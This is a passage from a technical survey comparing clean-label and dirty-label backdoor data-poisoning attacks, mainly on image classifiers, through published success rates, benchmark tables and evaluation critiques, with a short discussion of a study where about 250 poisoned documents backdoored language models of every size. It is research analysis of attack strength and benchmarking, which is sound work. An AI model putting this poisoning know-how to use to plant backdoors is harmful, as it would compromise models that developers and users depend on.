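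Dao and colleagues' method helps explain their result. The attacker alters a few target-class pictures so that training on them has a similar effect on the model to training on a collection of mislabelled photographs of the trigger object. One altered picture can therefore carry information from many photographs of the object, while an ordinary mislabelled poison is a single photograph. The two kinds of attack they compare thus differ in whether the poisons are optimized as well as in whether the labels are correct. An attacker who controls the labels could also optimize mislabelled pictures.

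### An optimized trigger with both kinds of label

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* supplies the missing result for a different optimized attack. The attacker has the entire clean dataset and trains a network on it, then uses that network to compute a small change that pushes a picture towards a chosen class. In the dirty-label version, the attacker pushes a picture of a truck towards "bird" and labels it "bird". In the clean-label version, the attacker pushes a picture of a bird further towards "bird" and keeps its label. At test time, the attacker can push any picture towards any class. The largest change to a pixel is 5% of the full range, or about 13/255.

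The paper runs both versions beside a fixed patch, with a different patch for each target class. At a global poison rate of 10%, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Patch, false labels | Patch, correct labels | Optimized, false labels | Optimized, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 46.28% | 98.89% | 86.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.60% | 10.84% | 99.92% | 92.22% |
| GTSRB | 94.25% | 0.03% | 95.12% | 39.83% |
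| Tiny ImageNet | 5.03% | 0.83% | 63.52% | 24.01% |

The optimized trigger does better with false labels in every row. On CIFAR-10, it cuts the advantage of false labels from 89 points to 8. On traffic signs, an advantage of 55 points remains. On Tiny ImageNet, the advantage grows from 4 points to 40, because the patch was too weak for labels to make much difference.

Optimizing the trigger also helps the dirty-label attacker, but the benefit is harder to see at a 10% poisoning rate because the patch already succeeds almost 100% of the time on two datasets. At a 1% rate with false labels, the patch reached 23.6% success on GTSRB and the optimized trigger reached 85.48%. A clean-label attack that matched the mislabelled patch on that dataset would still succeed far less often than the mislabelled optimized trigger.

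The paper also tested higher rates, which gives a rough idea of the budget ratio:

| Dataset | False labels, 1% of the training set | Correct labels, 50% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.13% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.53% | 96.68% |
| GTSRB | 85.48% | 42.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.23% | 55.57% |

On the first three datasets, the dirty-label attack succeeds more often with 1% of the data poisoned than the clean-label attack does with 50%. If success rises with the amount of poison, R is above 50 at the success rates in the middle column. On CIFAR-10, both versions succeed more than 96% of the time, so this result mostly reflects the last few percentage points rather than the attack as a whole. On GTSRB, the clean-label attack's success rate is more than 40 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a success rate of 55.57% requires poisoning between 1% and 10% of the data for the dirty-label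 attack and between 10% and 50% for the clean-label attack, so R is between 1 and 50.

These results rule out the general claim that label control stops helping once the attacker optimizes the trigger. They don't show whether it would help *NARCISSUS* or *Checkerboard*, which use one pattern for every image and have one target class. The attacks tested here use a different pattern for each image, and the model has to learn a backdoor for every class at once. The clean-label version is also at a disadvantage because pushing a bird further towards "bird" makes it easier to classify, and by the gradient argument, the model learns little about the trigger from easy examples. Consistent with this, raising the poison from 10% to 50% of the training set increased clean-label success only slightly on two of the datasets, by about one point on SVHN and three on GTSRB.

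### Triggers that work without any poison

Some of the success in these tables comes from the trigger itself rather than from poisoning. A pattern computed to look like evidence for "bird" is an adversarial perturbation, so it may fool even a model trained only on clean data.

The positive-trigger experiments include the measurement needed to separate the two effects. The researchers trained two clean networks from different random starting points, used one to compute the triggers and tested them on the other. They then poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with false labels, trained a new model and tested again, this time with a single target class:

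| Trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| BadNets patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |

The two attacks' success rates look identical on the poisoned model, but poisoning accounts for 99 points of the patch's success rate and only 25 points of the optimized trigger's. In a second test, four different networks computed triggers limited to 8/255, and poisoning raised the success rate by 34 points on average. On the clean model, the success rate ranged from 41% to 76%, depending on which network had computed the trigger.

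If a trigger already fools a clean model 75% of the time, the budget ratio R is meaningless for success rates below 75%. Both attackers need no poison to reach 50%, for example, so R would be 0/0. Above 75%, R compares only the poison needed to raise the success rate beyond that baseline. The baseline also matters for the 92.22% success rate with correct labels on CIFAR-10. If about 75% of triggered pictures would have fooled a clean model anyway, correctly labelled poison turned roughly two-thirds of the remaining failures into successes, and mislabelled poison turned nearly all of them. These shares are approximate because the clean-model figures come from slightly different tests, one of them with a smaller perturbation bound. The paper gives no clean-model figures for GTSRB or SVHN, where extra correctly labelled poison made little difference.

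A proper control applies the same trigger, at the same test strength, to a model with the same architecture and training data but without the poison. That model also can't be the one that produced the trigger. *Checkerboard* meets these conditions and repeats the control with a trigger 1.5 times as strong, which gave 5.18% on CIFAR-10.

The control for *NARCISSUS* is less clear. Zeng and colleagues list success rates for clean models of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny ImageNet. They put each figure beside eight attacks with several different triggers, but don't say which trigger it is for. They also put the same 0.44% beside a different set of triggers, the smooth patterns. A clean model is unlikely to respond to a corner patch, a blended picture and a bird-like pattern at exactly the same rate. In another test, they trained a model with a defence and no poison, and listed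 its attack success as "NA".

This control matters more for *NARCISSUS* than for most attacks, because its trigger seems to go against the gradient argument. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry made their bird images harder to classify so that the model would rely on the trigger. The *NARCISSUS* trigger makes birds easier to classify, so each poisoned image should produce a smaller gradient on the trigger's weight.

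One possible explanation is that the pattern has a head start, since the model already treats its features as signs of a bird. In the two-class model from earlier, the trigger's weight has to rise from 0 to 4, which takes about 2,930 units of training time with correct labels. If it starts at 3, the last stretch from 3 to 4 still takes

1 + e⁸ − e⁷ ≈ 1,885

units. Three-quarters of the distance saves only about a third of the time, because the pull is weakest at the end. With false labels, the same head start cuts the time from 5 units to 1.6. So a partial head start doesn't explain why 25 correctly labelled birds are enough. Either the pattern comes very close to fooling a clean model by itself, or deep networks pick up this kind of pattern much faster than a model with a single trigger weight does.

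The *Hide in Plain Sight* experiments favour the second possibility. Their trigger is also a single pattern optimized on a surrogate at 16/255, and success rates on clean models were at most 1.34% across three networks and three datasets. Chen and colleagues don't say which trigger produced those figures either, but they also plotted how a clean ResNet-18 represents cats with their own trigger, and the triggered cats stayed among the ordinary cats. After poisoning, they appeared among the birds. An optimized pattern's success can therefore depend almost entirely on the poison. One more test on a clean model would show whether this is also true of the *NARCISSUS* pattern, especially on PubFig, where three altered photographs gave a success rate of 99.89%.

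## Benchmarks that hold the setup fixed

*NARCISSUS* and *Checkerboard* each test their own attack with their own choice of networks, training recipes and trigger strengths. In a benchmark, one team runs many attacks under the same conditions, so a difference in success is more likely to come from the attacks. Two benchmarks include clean-label backdoors. One, from 2021, compares six attacks, none of which uses false labels. The other, BackdoorBench, tests both dirty-label and clean-label attacks at five poison rates.

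### A common test for six attacks

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) examines how much published success rates depend on the details of each experiment. The attacks date from 2018 to 2020, so the rankings are outdated, but the method is still useful.

Two of the attacks are backdoors: the label-consistent attack of Tsipras and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. The other four are feature collision (the *Poison Frogs* attack), convex polytope, bullseye polytope and *Witches' Brew*. These four have no trigger and are designed to make the model misclassify one particular test image.

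Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced an original experiment for four of the attacks. For the label-consistent attack, they altered 500 CIFAR-10 images by up to 16/255, added a 3 × 3 patch and trained a narrow residual network from scratch. For the hidden-trigger attack, they altered 800 images, used an 8 × 8 patch and retrained only the last layer of a small network that had already learned CIFAR-10. They ran each test 100 times, choosing classes and images at random each time. Each trial counts as one success or failure, so these success rates are shares of trials, not of test images.

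All six attacks then go through a common test. The victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops. The attacker may alter 500 images, by at most 8/255 per pixel, and a backdoor attacker may use any 5 × 5 patch. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the victim uses a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11. The random choices of classes and images are the same for every attack.

| Attack | Original experiment | Common test |
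|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.67% |
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | not rebuilt | 2.33% |
| *Witches' Brew* | not rebuilt | 26.0% |

The right-hand column averages 100 trials on each of the three networks, so 1.00% is three successes in 300. The label-consistent attack therefore did hardly better than no attack, since a network that is 94% accurate and spreads its errors evenly would assign an image to any given wrong class about 0.7% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, where 250 altered images are half of the target class, both backdoor attacks failed in all 25 trials.

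### Changing one condition at a time

To find out which conditions mattered, the team went back to the original experiments and changed them one at a time. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) give the results in the preprint of the same paper:

| Change to the original experiment | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Normalised images, random flips and crops | 1% | 11% |
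| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 86% (no change) | 2% |
| 3 × 3 patch | 86% (no change) | 20% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 100% | 69% (no change) |
| The other attack's patch design | 2% | 51% |

Augmentation alone defeated the label-consistent attack, and halving the perturbation bound nearly did too. The hidden-trigger attack depended more on the network, which makes sense because it imitates the features of a network the attacker knows. Patch size changed its success rate by 49 points. The oddest result is in the last row, where replacing one small patch with another of the same size cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 86% to 2%, so even "a 3 × 3 patch" doesn't fully describe a trigger.

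The effect of the perturbation bound on the hidden-trigger attack is uncertain. The preprint gives the original experiment's bound as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, and the patch-swap result implies a starting success rate of 59%, not 69%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the choice of classes for only two of the triggerless attacks. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the class pair its designers had used and 92% of the time on random pairs. For convex polytope, the rates were 83% and 88%. The original pair was, if anything, harder in both cases. The team describes success as highly dependent on the class pair, but convex polytope's five-point difference is about the size of its margin of error.

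Adding more poisoned images did not make the backdoor attacks effective in a transfer-learning version of the benchmark, where the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network on 250 images per class. With 50, 100 and 250 poisoned images (the last being every image in the class), feature collision succeeded in 23%, 59% and 93% of trials against a network the attacker knew. The label-consistent attack succeeded in 5%, 2% and 1%, and the hidden-trigger attack in 7%, 2% and 10%.

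These results don't measure the budget ratio, because the benchmark contains no dirty-label attack. Under these rules, the clean-label poison count for 50% success is above the ceiling, but the dirty-label count could be 10 images or 1,000. A dirty-label attack might also fail to reach 50%, since a solid BadNets patch would break the 8/255 limit and a faint one might fail regardless of the labels.

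### Is the budget a count or a percentage?

Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to stating budgets as percentages. They held the poison rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the poison count rose from 5 to 500. If the percentage were all that mattered, success would have stayed the same. The paper singles out the curves for feature collision and convex polytope, two triggerless attacks, which cross: convex polytope is stronger on small training sets and feature collision on large ones. The preprint's appendix has the figures for the backdoor attacks too:

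| Poisoned images | Training images | Convex polytope | Feature collision | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 100% | 46% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 88% | 63% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 55% | 72% | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 43% | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 26% | 78% | 92% | 53% |

At a fixed poison rate, the label-consistent attack goes from failure to near-certain success as the dataset size changes. A statement such as "the attack works at a 1% poison rate" is therefore incomplete without the dataset size.

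The experiment doesn't prove that only the number of poisoned images matters, because the amount of clean data rises with it. A network trained from scratch on 500 images learns little about the trigger or anything else. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned percentage of their training data was smaller by the same factor.

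Their result supports counting examples, but it doesn't directly address the gap between false and correct labels, because pretraining text has no labels. The model learns to predict what comes next, and the attacker writes both the trigger and the text that follows it. This makes the attack more like a dirty-label one, and the study has no matching condition in which an honest person writes the continuation. The number of examples a clean-label attack needs might not stay constant in the same way. By the gradient argument, more clean data could make natural features more reliable, so training would push the model less toward using the trigger.

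BackdoorBench contains a rougher comparison for images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the BadNets patch succeeds 1.23% of the time on CIFAR-10. Wu, Chen and colleagues report high success at the same poisoning rate on ImageNet in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. That rate amounts to 50 images on CIFAR-10 and about 1,280 on ImageNet. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including image size, but the percentage doesn't predict the outcome.

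Clean-label attackers are also limited by the share of the target class they can poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. For each class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14. Someone who controls one such website might poison a tenth of a class, which is 0.01% of the training set if there are 1,000 classes of equal size.

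### False and correct labels in BackdoorBench

The 2022 version of BackdoorBench has eight attacks, five networks, four datasets and global poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. All attacks aim every other class at class 0, and the optimiser and training schedule are the same for all the attacks that only poison data. BadNets uses a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner, and Blended mixes in a Hello Kitty picture at 20%. Both use false labels. The label-consistent attack and SIG's stripes keep the labels correct. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and no defence:

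| Poisoned images | Rate | BadNets, false labels | Blended, false labels | Label-consistent, correct labels | SIG, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.23% | 56.11% | 4.67% | 41.27% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 50.06% | 93.30% | 18.61% | 82.43% |
| 500 | 1% | 74.73% | 94.88% | 90.63% | 83.40% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 88.74% | 99.61% | 99.50% | 97.09% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 95.03% | 99.92% | 99.92% | 98.27% |

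SIG, a clean-label attack from 2019, beats BadNets at every rate. Blended beats both. If success rises steadily with the poison count, the table gives a range for the budget ratio at 90% success:

| Clean-label attack | Compared with BadNets | Compared with Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.05 to 0.2 | 1 to 10 |
| SIG | 0.1 to 1 | 2 to 50 |

The label-consistent attack needs at most a fifth as many poisoned images as BadNets, but up to ten times as many as Blended. At 50% success, however, it needs at least as many as BadNets, and perhaps ten times as many.

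BadNets may be weak in this setup. It needs more than 2,500 images for 90% success, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found about 75 very effective. Wu and colleagues suggest in a 2024 version of the benchmark that random cropping during training may cut off BadNets' small trigger. They also found that success depended strongly on the trigger, with larger patches, heavier blending and stronger stripes all increasing it. BackdoorBench fixes the training recipe but doesn't give its attacks equally visible triggers, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the labels.

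The choice of network can matter even more. These are the rates with 500 poisoned images on all five:

| Network | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 74.73% | 94.88% | 90.63% | 83.40% |
| VGG-19 | 83.98% | 89.53% | 12.82% | 83.77% |
| DenseNet-161 | 16.32% | 79.32% | 5.31% | 82.66% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 3.29% | 87.06% | 6.07% | 80.79% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 3.80% | 10.86% | 6.16% | 3.87% |

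The label-consistent attack works on one network out of five. On DenseNet-161, SIG does slightly better than Blended, so false labels give Blended no visible advantage there with this much poisoned data. The EfficientNet figures are the least informative because that network classified only 53% to 64% of clean images correctly and had apparently learned little.

Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed for the main tables. They then repeated the budget curves with five seeds and found that results varied little when no defence was used, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the large gaps. But all the runs use class 0 as the target, and Tsipras and colleagues found that clean-label success varies considerably between target classes.

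### Where the clean-label attacks run out of images

At the 10% rate, the two clean-label attacks poison every image of the target class. Clean accuracy drops to about 84.5%, from more than 93% when they poison half the class. The target class is a tenth of the test set, so a nine-point loss suggests that accuracy on that class collapsed, as Tsipras and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class. The dirty-label attacks also poison 5,000 images at this rate but keep clean accuracy above 91%.

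On the other datasets, the ceiling arrives sooner. The table gives the share of the target class that a clean-label attacker would have to poison at each of the benchmark's rates, assuming an average-sized class in GTSRB:

| Global rate | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 43% | 100% | impossible |
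| 5% | 50% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 10% | 100% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Seven of the 20 combinations are impossible, and three more require poisoning every example in the class. Wu and colleagues compare datasets at a 5% poisoning rate, but only CIFAR-10 allows a clean-label attack with a single target at that rate. Their comparison therefore can't show how the gap changes on harder datasets.

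*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) tests both kinds of attack on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Its poison counts are multiples of 99, the number of non-target classes. With randomly chosen images, Blended with false labels succeeded 37.53% of the time with 99 poisoned images, 59.98% with 198 and 81.47% with 495. SIG with correct labels succeeded 22.08% of the time with 396 and 43.95% with 495, which is all but five of the images in the target class. SIG therefore needs between two and five times as many images as Blended to reach a 44% success rate.

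In the same test, a small class also limited the gain from choosing which images to poison. With 495 poisoned images, a method that learns which ones to choose raised Blended's success rate from 81.47% to 93.29%, but SIG's only from 43.95% to 46.43%. SIG had to take its 495 images from a class of 500, so the method had almost no choice to make.

### The price of a single setup

The label-consistent attack has very different success rates in the two benchmarks. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, its success rate is 90.63% on BackdoorBench's main network and 1.00% in the common test of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Both limit the adversarial change to 8/255, but Schwarzschild and colleagues also apply that limit to the patch, while BackdoorBench leaves the patch visible. Wu and colleagues found that success fell significantly when they reduced the patch below 0.2 on a scale that runs up to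 1. If 1 means full strength, a limit of 8/255 is about 0.03 on that scale. The benchmarks also use different networks and scoring methods, so the patch may not fully explain the gap.

The common test is arguably unfair to some attacks. The final label-consistent attack puts a pattern in all four corners, which a single 5 × 5 patch can't reproduce, so the benchmark scored an earlier version. Saha and colleagues built the hidden-trigger attack for a victim who retrains only the last layer of a known network, but the 2.67% comes from training a whole network from scratch. The transfer-learning test suits their attack better, but it allows only 25 poisoned images and uses the lower perturbation bound. The attack scored 10% there according to the main results and 2% according to the preprint's appendix.

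Attacks that use test-time amplification could have a similar problem in BackdoorBench, where the standard tests use the same trigger in training and testing.

However, an attacker who only supplies data can't choose the victim's training setup. Flips, crops and a ResNet-18 are ordinary choices, and an attack that fails against them is less dangerous than its original score suggests. Wu and colleagues argue against tuning every attack separately in every test because they consider sensitivity to settings part of an attack's performance. As a compromise, they used the settings that each attack's designers recommended, or looked for ones that reproduced the original results, and then kept those settings as they changed the poison rate, dataset and network.

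That is a reasonable way to rank attacks on a given victim, but a budget ratio is less reliable, because a setup that hurts one side changes the ratio directly. The faint patches and cropping in the common test put the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage. In BackdoorBench, the small white square puts BadNets at a disadvantage and makes clean-label attacks seem to need fewer poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. A fairer test would hold both attackers to the same limits on trigger visibility and let each choose a trigger within them.

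Neither benchmark has tested the strongest clean-label attacks in this way. The public leaderboard from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists the same five transfer-learning attacks and scores as their paper. BackdoorBench has grown more, and by July 2024 Wu and colleagues had implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and run 11,492 evaluations, with newer networks including a vision transformer. The 20 attacks don't include NARCISSUS or Sleeper Agent. Wu and colleagues exclude methods that have many steps or settings or are hard to reproduce, which may keep out the optimized clean-label attacks that need the fewest images.

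## The same attack scored differently by different papers

Neither benchmark includes *NARCISSUS* or Sleeper Agent. Outside tests of these attacks come mainly from researchers comparing them with their own methods, and the scores for a single attack can differ by more than 90 points. The table shows the scores that different papers report for four attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Tested by | Poisoned images | Limit in training | Trigger at test | Scope | Success rate |
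|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NARCISSUS* | Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 3 times as strong | all-to-one | 97.36% |
| *NARCISSUS* | *Wicked Oddities* | 25 | 16/255 | 3 times as strong | all-to-one | 56.16% |
| *NARCISSUS* | *Checkerboard* | 20 | 10/255 | as in training | all-to-one | 0.53% |
| *NARCISSUS* | *Checkerboard*, appendix | 500 | as published | as published | all-to-one | 50.1% |
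| Label-consistent | Souri and colleagues | 500 | 16/255 | patch | source-specific | 3.66% |
| Label-consistent | Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | full-strength patch | all-to-one | 3.21% |
| Label-consistent | *Checkerboard* | 20 | 10/255 | as in training | all-to-one | 0.57% |
| Label-consistent | *Checkerboard*, appendix | 500 | as published | as published | all-to-one | 23.12% |
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues | 500 | 16/255 | full-strength patch | source-specific | 85.27% |
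| Sleeper Agent | Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | full-strength patch | source-specific | 6.00% |
| Sleeper Agent | *Checkerboard* | 20 | 10/255 | as in training | source-specific | 0.70% |
| Sleeper Agent | *Checkerboard*, appendix | 500 | as published | as published | source-specific | 61.3% |
| BadNets patch, correct labels | Tsipras and colleagues | 1,250 | none | same patch | all-to-one | above 50% for one class in ten |
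| BadNets patch, correct labels | *Wicked Oddities* | 1,000 | none | same patch | all-to-one | 78.28% |
| BadNets patch, correct labels | Zeng and colleagues | 25 | none | same patch | all-to-one | 2.60% |

*Wicked Oddities* describes its run of *NARCISSUS* as the original attack without modification, so the table assumes that the run used the original trigger strengths. The score that Souri and colleagues report for the label-consistent attack is an average over three networks.

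### Three scores for *NARCISSUS*

Zeng and colleagues and *Wicked Oddities* both poisoned 25 randomly chosen images, trained a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs, yet their scores are 41 points apart. They used different training schedules and probably different target classes, since Zeng and colleagues chose birds and *Wicked Oddities* used aeroplanes in its other CIFAR-10 tests.

Much of the clean-label attack's nine-point lead over mislabelled BadNets images may come from tuning. Zeng and colleagues tried 20 combinations of two settings, the amount of fine-tuning for the surrogate and the number of steps in the search for the pattern, and adopted the best one. Success ranged from 70.63% to 97.36%. The median was about 88%, almost exactly the rate they measured for BadNets, which had no comparable tuning.

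The choice of images matters even more. When *Wicked Oddities* replaced the random images with hard ones, chosen by the distance method described earlier, the success rate of *NARCISSUS* rose from 56.16% to 89.65%. With easy images it fell to 13.06%. A random set of 25 will rarely be all hard or all easy, so differences between random draws should be smaller than these. The 13.06% also gives a rough upper limit for the missing control, which is how often the trigger alone fools a clean model. Poison should only make a model more responsive to the trigger, so that rate is probably no more than about 13%, at least in this implementation.

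The 0.53% success rate in *Checkerboard* means that the attack did nothing. The model classified 95.25% of clean images correctly. If it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign 4.75 / 9 ≈ 0.53% of images from other classes to the target class without any backdoor. The label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent scored about the same, so the order of the three doesn't show which is strongest.

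The fainter trigger and the lack of amplification probably don't explain the gap. Zeng and colleagues still measured a success rate of about 31% with 25 images at a bound of 2/255. If they tripled that trigger at test time as usual, it reached 6/255, which is fainter than the 10/255 that *Checkerboard* used in both training and testing, and a stronger trigger should normally do better. Having 20 images instead of 25 is also unlikely to make such a difference. The rerun wasn't simply broken, since the same attack reached 11.42% on CIFAR-100 with 50 images, and 25.48% with a trigger 1.5 times as strong. That leaves the target class, the victim's training and the way each team built the surrogate and the pattern.

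In the appendix to *Checkerboard*, *NARCISSUS* scored 50.1% with the published settings and 500 poisoned images. As a rough estimate, restoring the settings recovers at most about half of the 97 points lost, and some of that recovery probably comes from using 20 times as many poisoned images as Zeng and colleagues did.

Those appendix figures may not be new measurements. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* also tested attacks with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and reported success rates of 50% for *NARCISSUS*, 23% for the label-consistent attack and 61% for Sleeper Agent. All three are within half a point of the appendix figures, and separate runs of such variable attacks would be unlikely to match so closely. With the same number of poisoned images but a different test condition, the earlier paper reported 92%, 96% and 71%, a difference of 73 points for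 the label-consistent attack.

### Older attacks with too few images

The label-consistent attack does badly in all three reruns by other teams, but for different reasons. Tsipras and colleagues found that their final version needs about 300 poisoned images to work, so success rates of 3.21% with 25 images and 0.57% with 20 are to be expected.

The 3.66% from Souri and colleagues is more surprising because they used 500 images. They made the patch more transparent until the whole alteration fitted within 16/255, as Schwarzschild and colleagues had done with a tighter limit. They also took their code from that benchmark, so their low score does not independently confirm its 1%.

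Most of Sleeper Agent's fall from 85.27% to 6.00% comes from the smaller poisoning budget. Souri and colleagues measured a success rate of 49.76% with 100 poisoned images and 24.71% with 50. If success halved again, it would be about 12% with 25 images. The rerun by Zeng and colleagues is lower than that, but it doesn't seriously contradict the original, where the margin of error on the smallest budget is already four points.

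*Checkerboard* tests Sleeper Agent with 20 poisoned images, a tighter bound and possibly a much weaker trigger. Souri and colleagues hide the trigger during training, then use a colourful patch at full strength at test time. *Checkerboard* sets the strength of the test trigger to the training limit of 10/255. If that rule also applied to the patch, Sleeper Agent was tested with a trigger about one twenty-fifth as strong as the one it was designed for.

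### What a tighter bound costs

Souri and colleagues measured the effect of the perturbation bound by keeping the number of poisoned images at 500 and changing only the limit on each pixel. They also measured how the success rate changes with the number of poisoned images at a bound of 16/255. The right-hand column uses that curve to give the range of poisoned images needed to reach the same success rate at 16/255.

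| Bound | Success with 500 images | Images needed at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.32% | 50 to 100 |
| 10/255 | 55.75% | 100 to 250 |
| 12/255 | 63.31% | 100 to 250 |
| 14/255 | 78.03% | 250 to 400 |
| 16/255 | 85.27% | 500 |

Halving the perturbation bound from 16/255 to 8/255 lowers this attack's success rate about as much as removing 80% to 90% of its poisoned images. That range is approximate because the margins of error are six to nine percentage points, but the effect is large. If one paper needs five times as many poisoned images as another, the entire difference could come from the first using 8/255 and the second using 16/255.

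A tight bound on pixel changes weakens some attacks more than others. The label-consistent attack has to fit both its patch and the change that makes the image hard to recognise within the bound. The chessboard attack only has to fit its pattern, which uses the full allowance at every pixel. A solid BadNets patch is usually exempt from the bound, which favours the dirty-label attack when the clean-label attack it is compared with has to stay faint.

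The largest change to a pixel is also an incomplete measure of visibility, because it ignores how many pixels change. The measure that Tsipras and colleagues used for their adversarial changes, the square root of the summed squares, does count them. For a change of c to each of n colour values, it is c√n. With 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and 27 in a 3 × 3 patch, the maximum sizes are:

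- 16 × √3,072 ≈ 887 for a whole-image pattern at 16/255
- 48 × √3,072 ≈ 2,660 for the same pattern at three times the strength
- 255 × √27 ≈ 1,325 for a solid 3 × 3 patch

The solid patch is more than five times as strong as the tripled *NARCISSUS* pattern when measured by largest change, but at most half as strong when measured by total size. Zeng and colleagues say their attack uses smaller perturbations than its rivals in both training and testing, which is true only on the first measure.

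### Amplification can replace poison

*Checkerboard* includes tests that measure how much extra poison would have the same effect as amplifying the trigger at test time. The victim models were two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The training trigger was always 10/255, and only the test trigger changed.

| Victim | Poisoned images | Same strength at test | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
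| CCT | 20 | 50.23% | 75.23% | 89.26% |
| CCT | 100 | 76.06% | 98.37% | 99.89% |
| ViT-Small | 20 | 35.77% | 58.73% | 79.63% |
| ViT-Small | 100 | 53.58% | 84.18% | 94.58% |

For either network, making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time raised the attack success rate about as much as using five times as many poisoned images. A study that strengthens the test trigger for only one of the two attacks could therefore misjudge the ratio of poisoned examples they need by a factor of five or more.

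Amplifying the trigger at test time can also make up for a faint training trigger. With 20 images and a ResNet-18, a chessboard trigger trained at 4/255 succeeded 37.47% of the time at that strength and 95.92% when the attacker raised it to 10/255 at test time, which is as good as training with 10/255. But amplification only helps if the model has already learned a backdoor. Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong raised the success rate of *NARCISSUS* only from 0.53% to 0.97% on CIFAR-10, and the label-consistent attack didn't improve.

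On the 100 ImageNet classes, amplifying only COMBAT, a clean-label attack that trains a network to generate its triggers, would rank it above the chessboard attack. COMBAT's success rate rose from 57.68% to 85.43% at 1.5 times the strength. The chessboard attack's success rate was 83.76% without amplification and 98.14% with it.

Amplifying the trigger at test time helps attacks with faint triggers most. A black-and-white patch at 255/255 can't be made stronger, so amplification tends to favour clean-label attacks over BadNets. Blended's trigger can be, and the 2017 face-recognition tests showed that a heavier blend at test time can almost double its success rate. Zeng and colleagues tripled the strength of their own trigger at test time but tested the mislabelled Blended attack at the same 51/255 it had in training. A dirty-label attacker could probably get more than Blended's 77.99% from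 the same 25 images.

### Which images count

Source-specific scoring usually makes an attack look more effective than it is. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the 6.00% for Sleeper Agent is for one source class, while the 3.21% for the label-consistent attack is for nine. They label this difference clearly, but anyone who copies the numbers into another table may leave the label out.

A source-specific score is also noisier because it depends on the pair of classes. Souri and colleagues report an average of 82.05% over 24 runs with random pairs and patches, and a standard error of 5.80 points. The spread between single runs is then about

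5.80 × √24 ≈ 28 points.

With three runs instead of 24, the standard error would be about 16 points. Averages also differ between experiments within the Sleeper Agent paper. With 500 images and a bound of 16/255, the attack scored 75.15% on a VGG11 in the main test and 86.60% in the comparison with other attacks, which used a different draw of class pairs. On a ResNet-18, it scored 85.27% in the main test and 78.84% in the comparison, so the network with the higher score changed.

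All-to-one attacks still depend on the target class, though some more than others. The choice hardly matters for the chessboard on CIFAR-10, where the class used for the main results beat the average of all ten by less than three points. *Wicked Oddities* found much larger differences on traffic signs, where it used SIG's stripes to poison a random 10% of four classes in turn:

| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Success rate |
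|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% |

In every row, 10% of the target class is poisoned. At that rate, a paper that attacked only the largest class could report 48% success, and a paper that attacked the class with 300 images could report failure. Success doesn't simply rise with the number of poisoned images either, since 15 worked better than 30.

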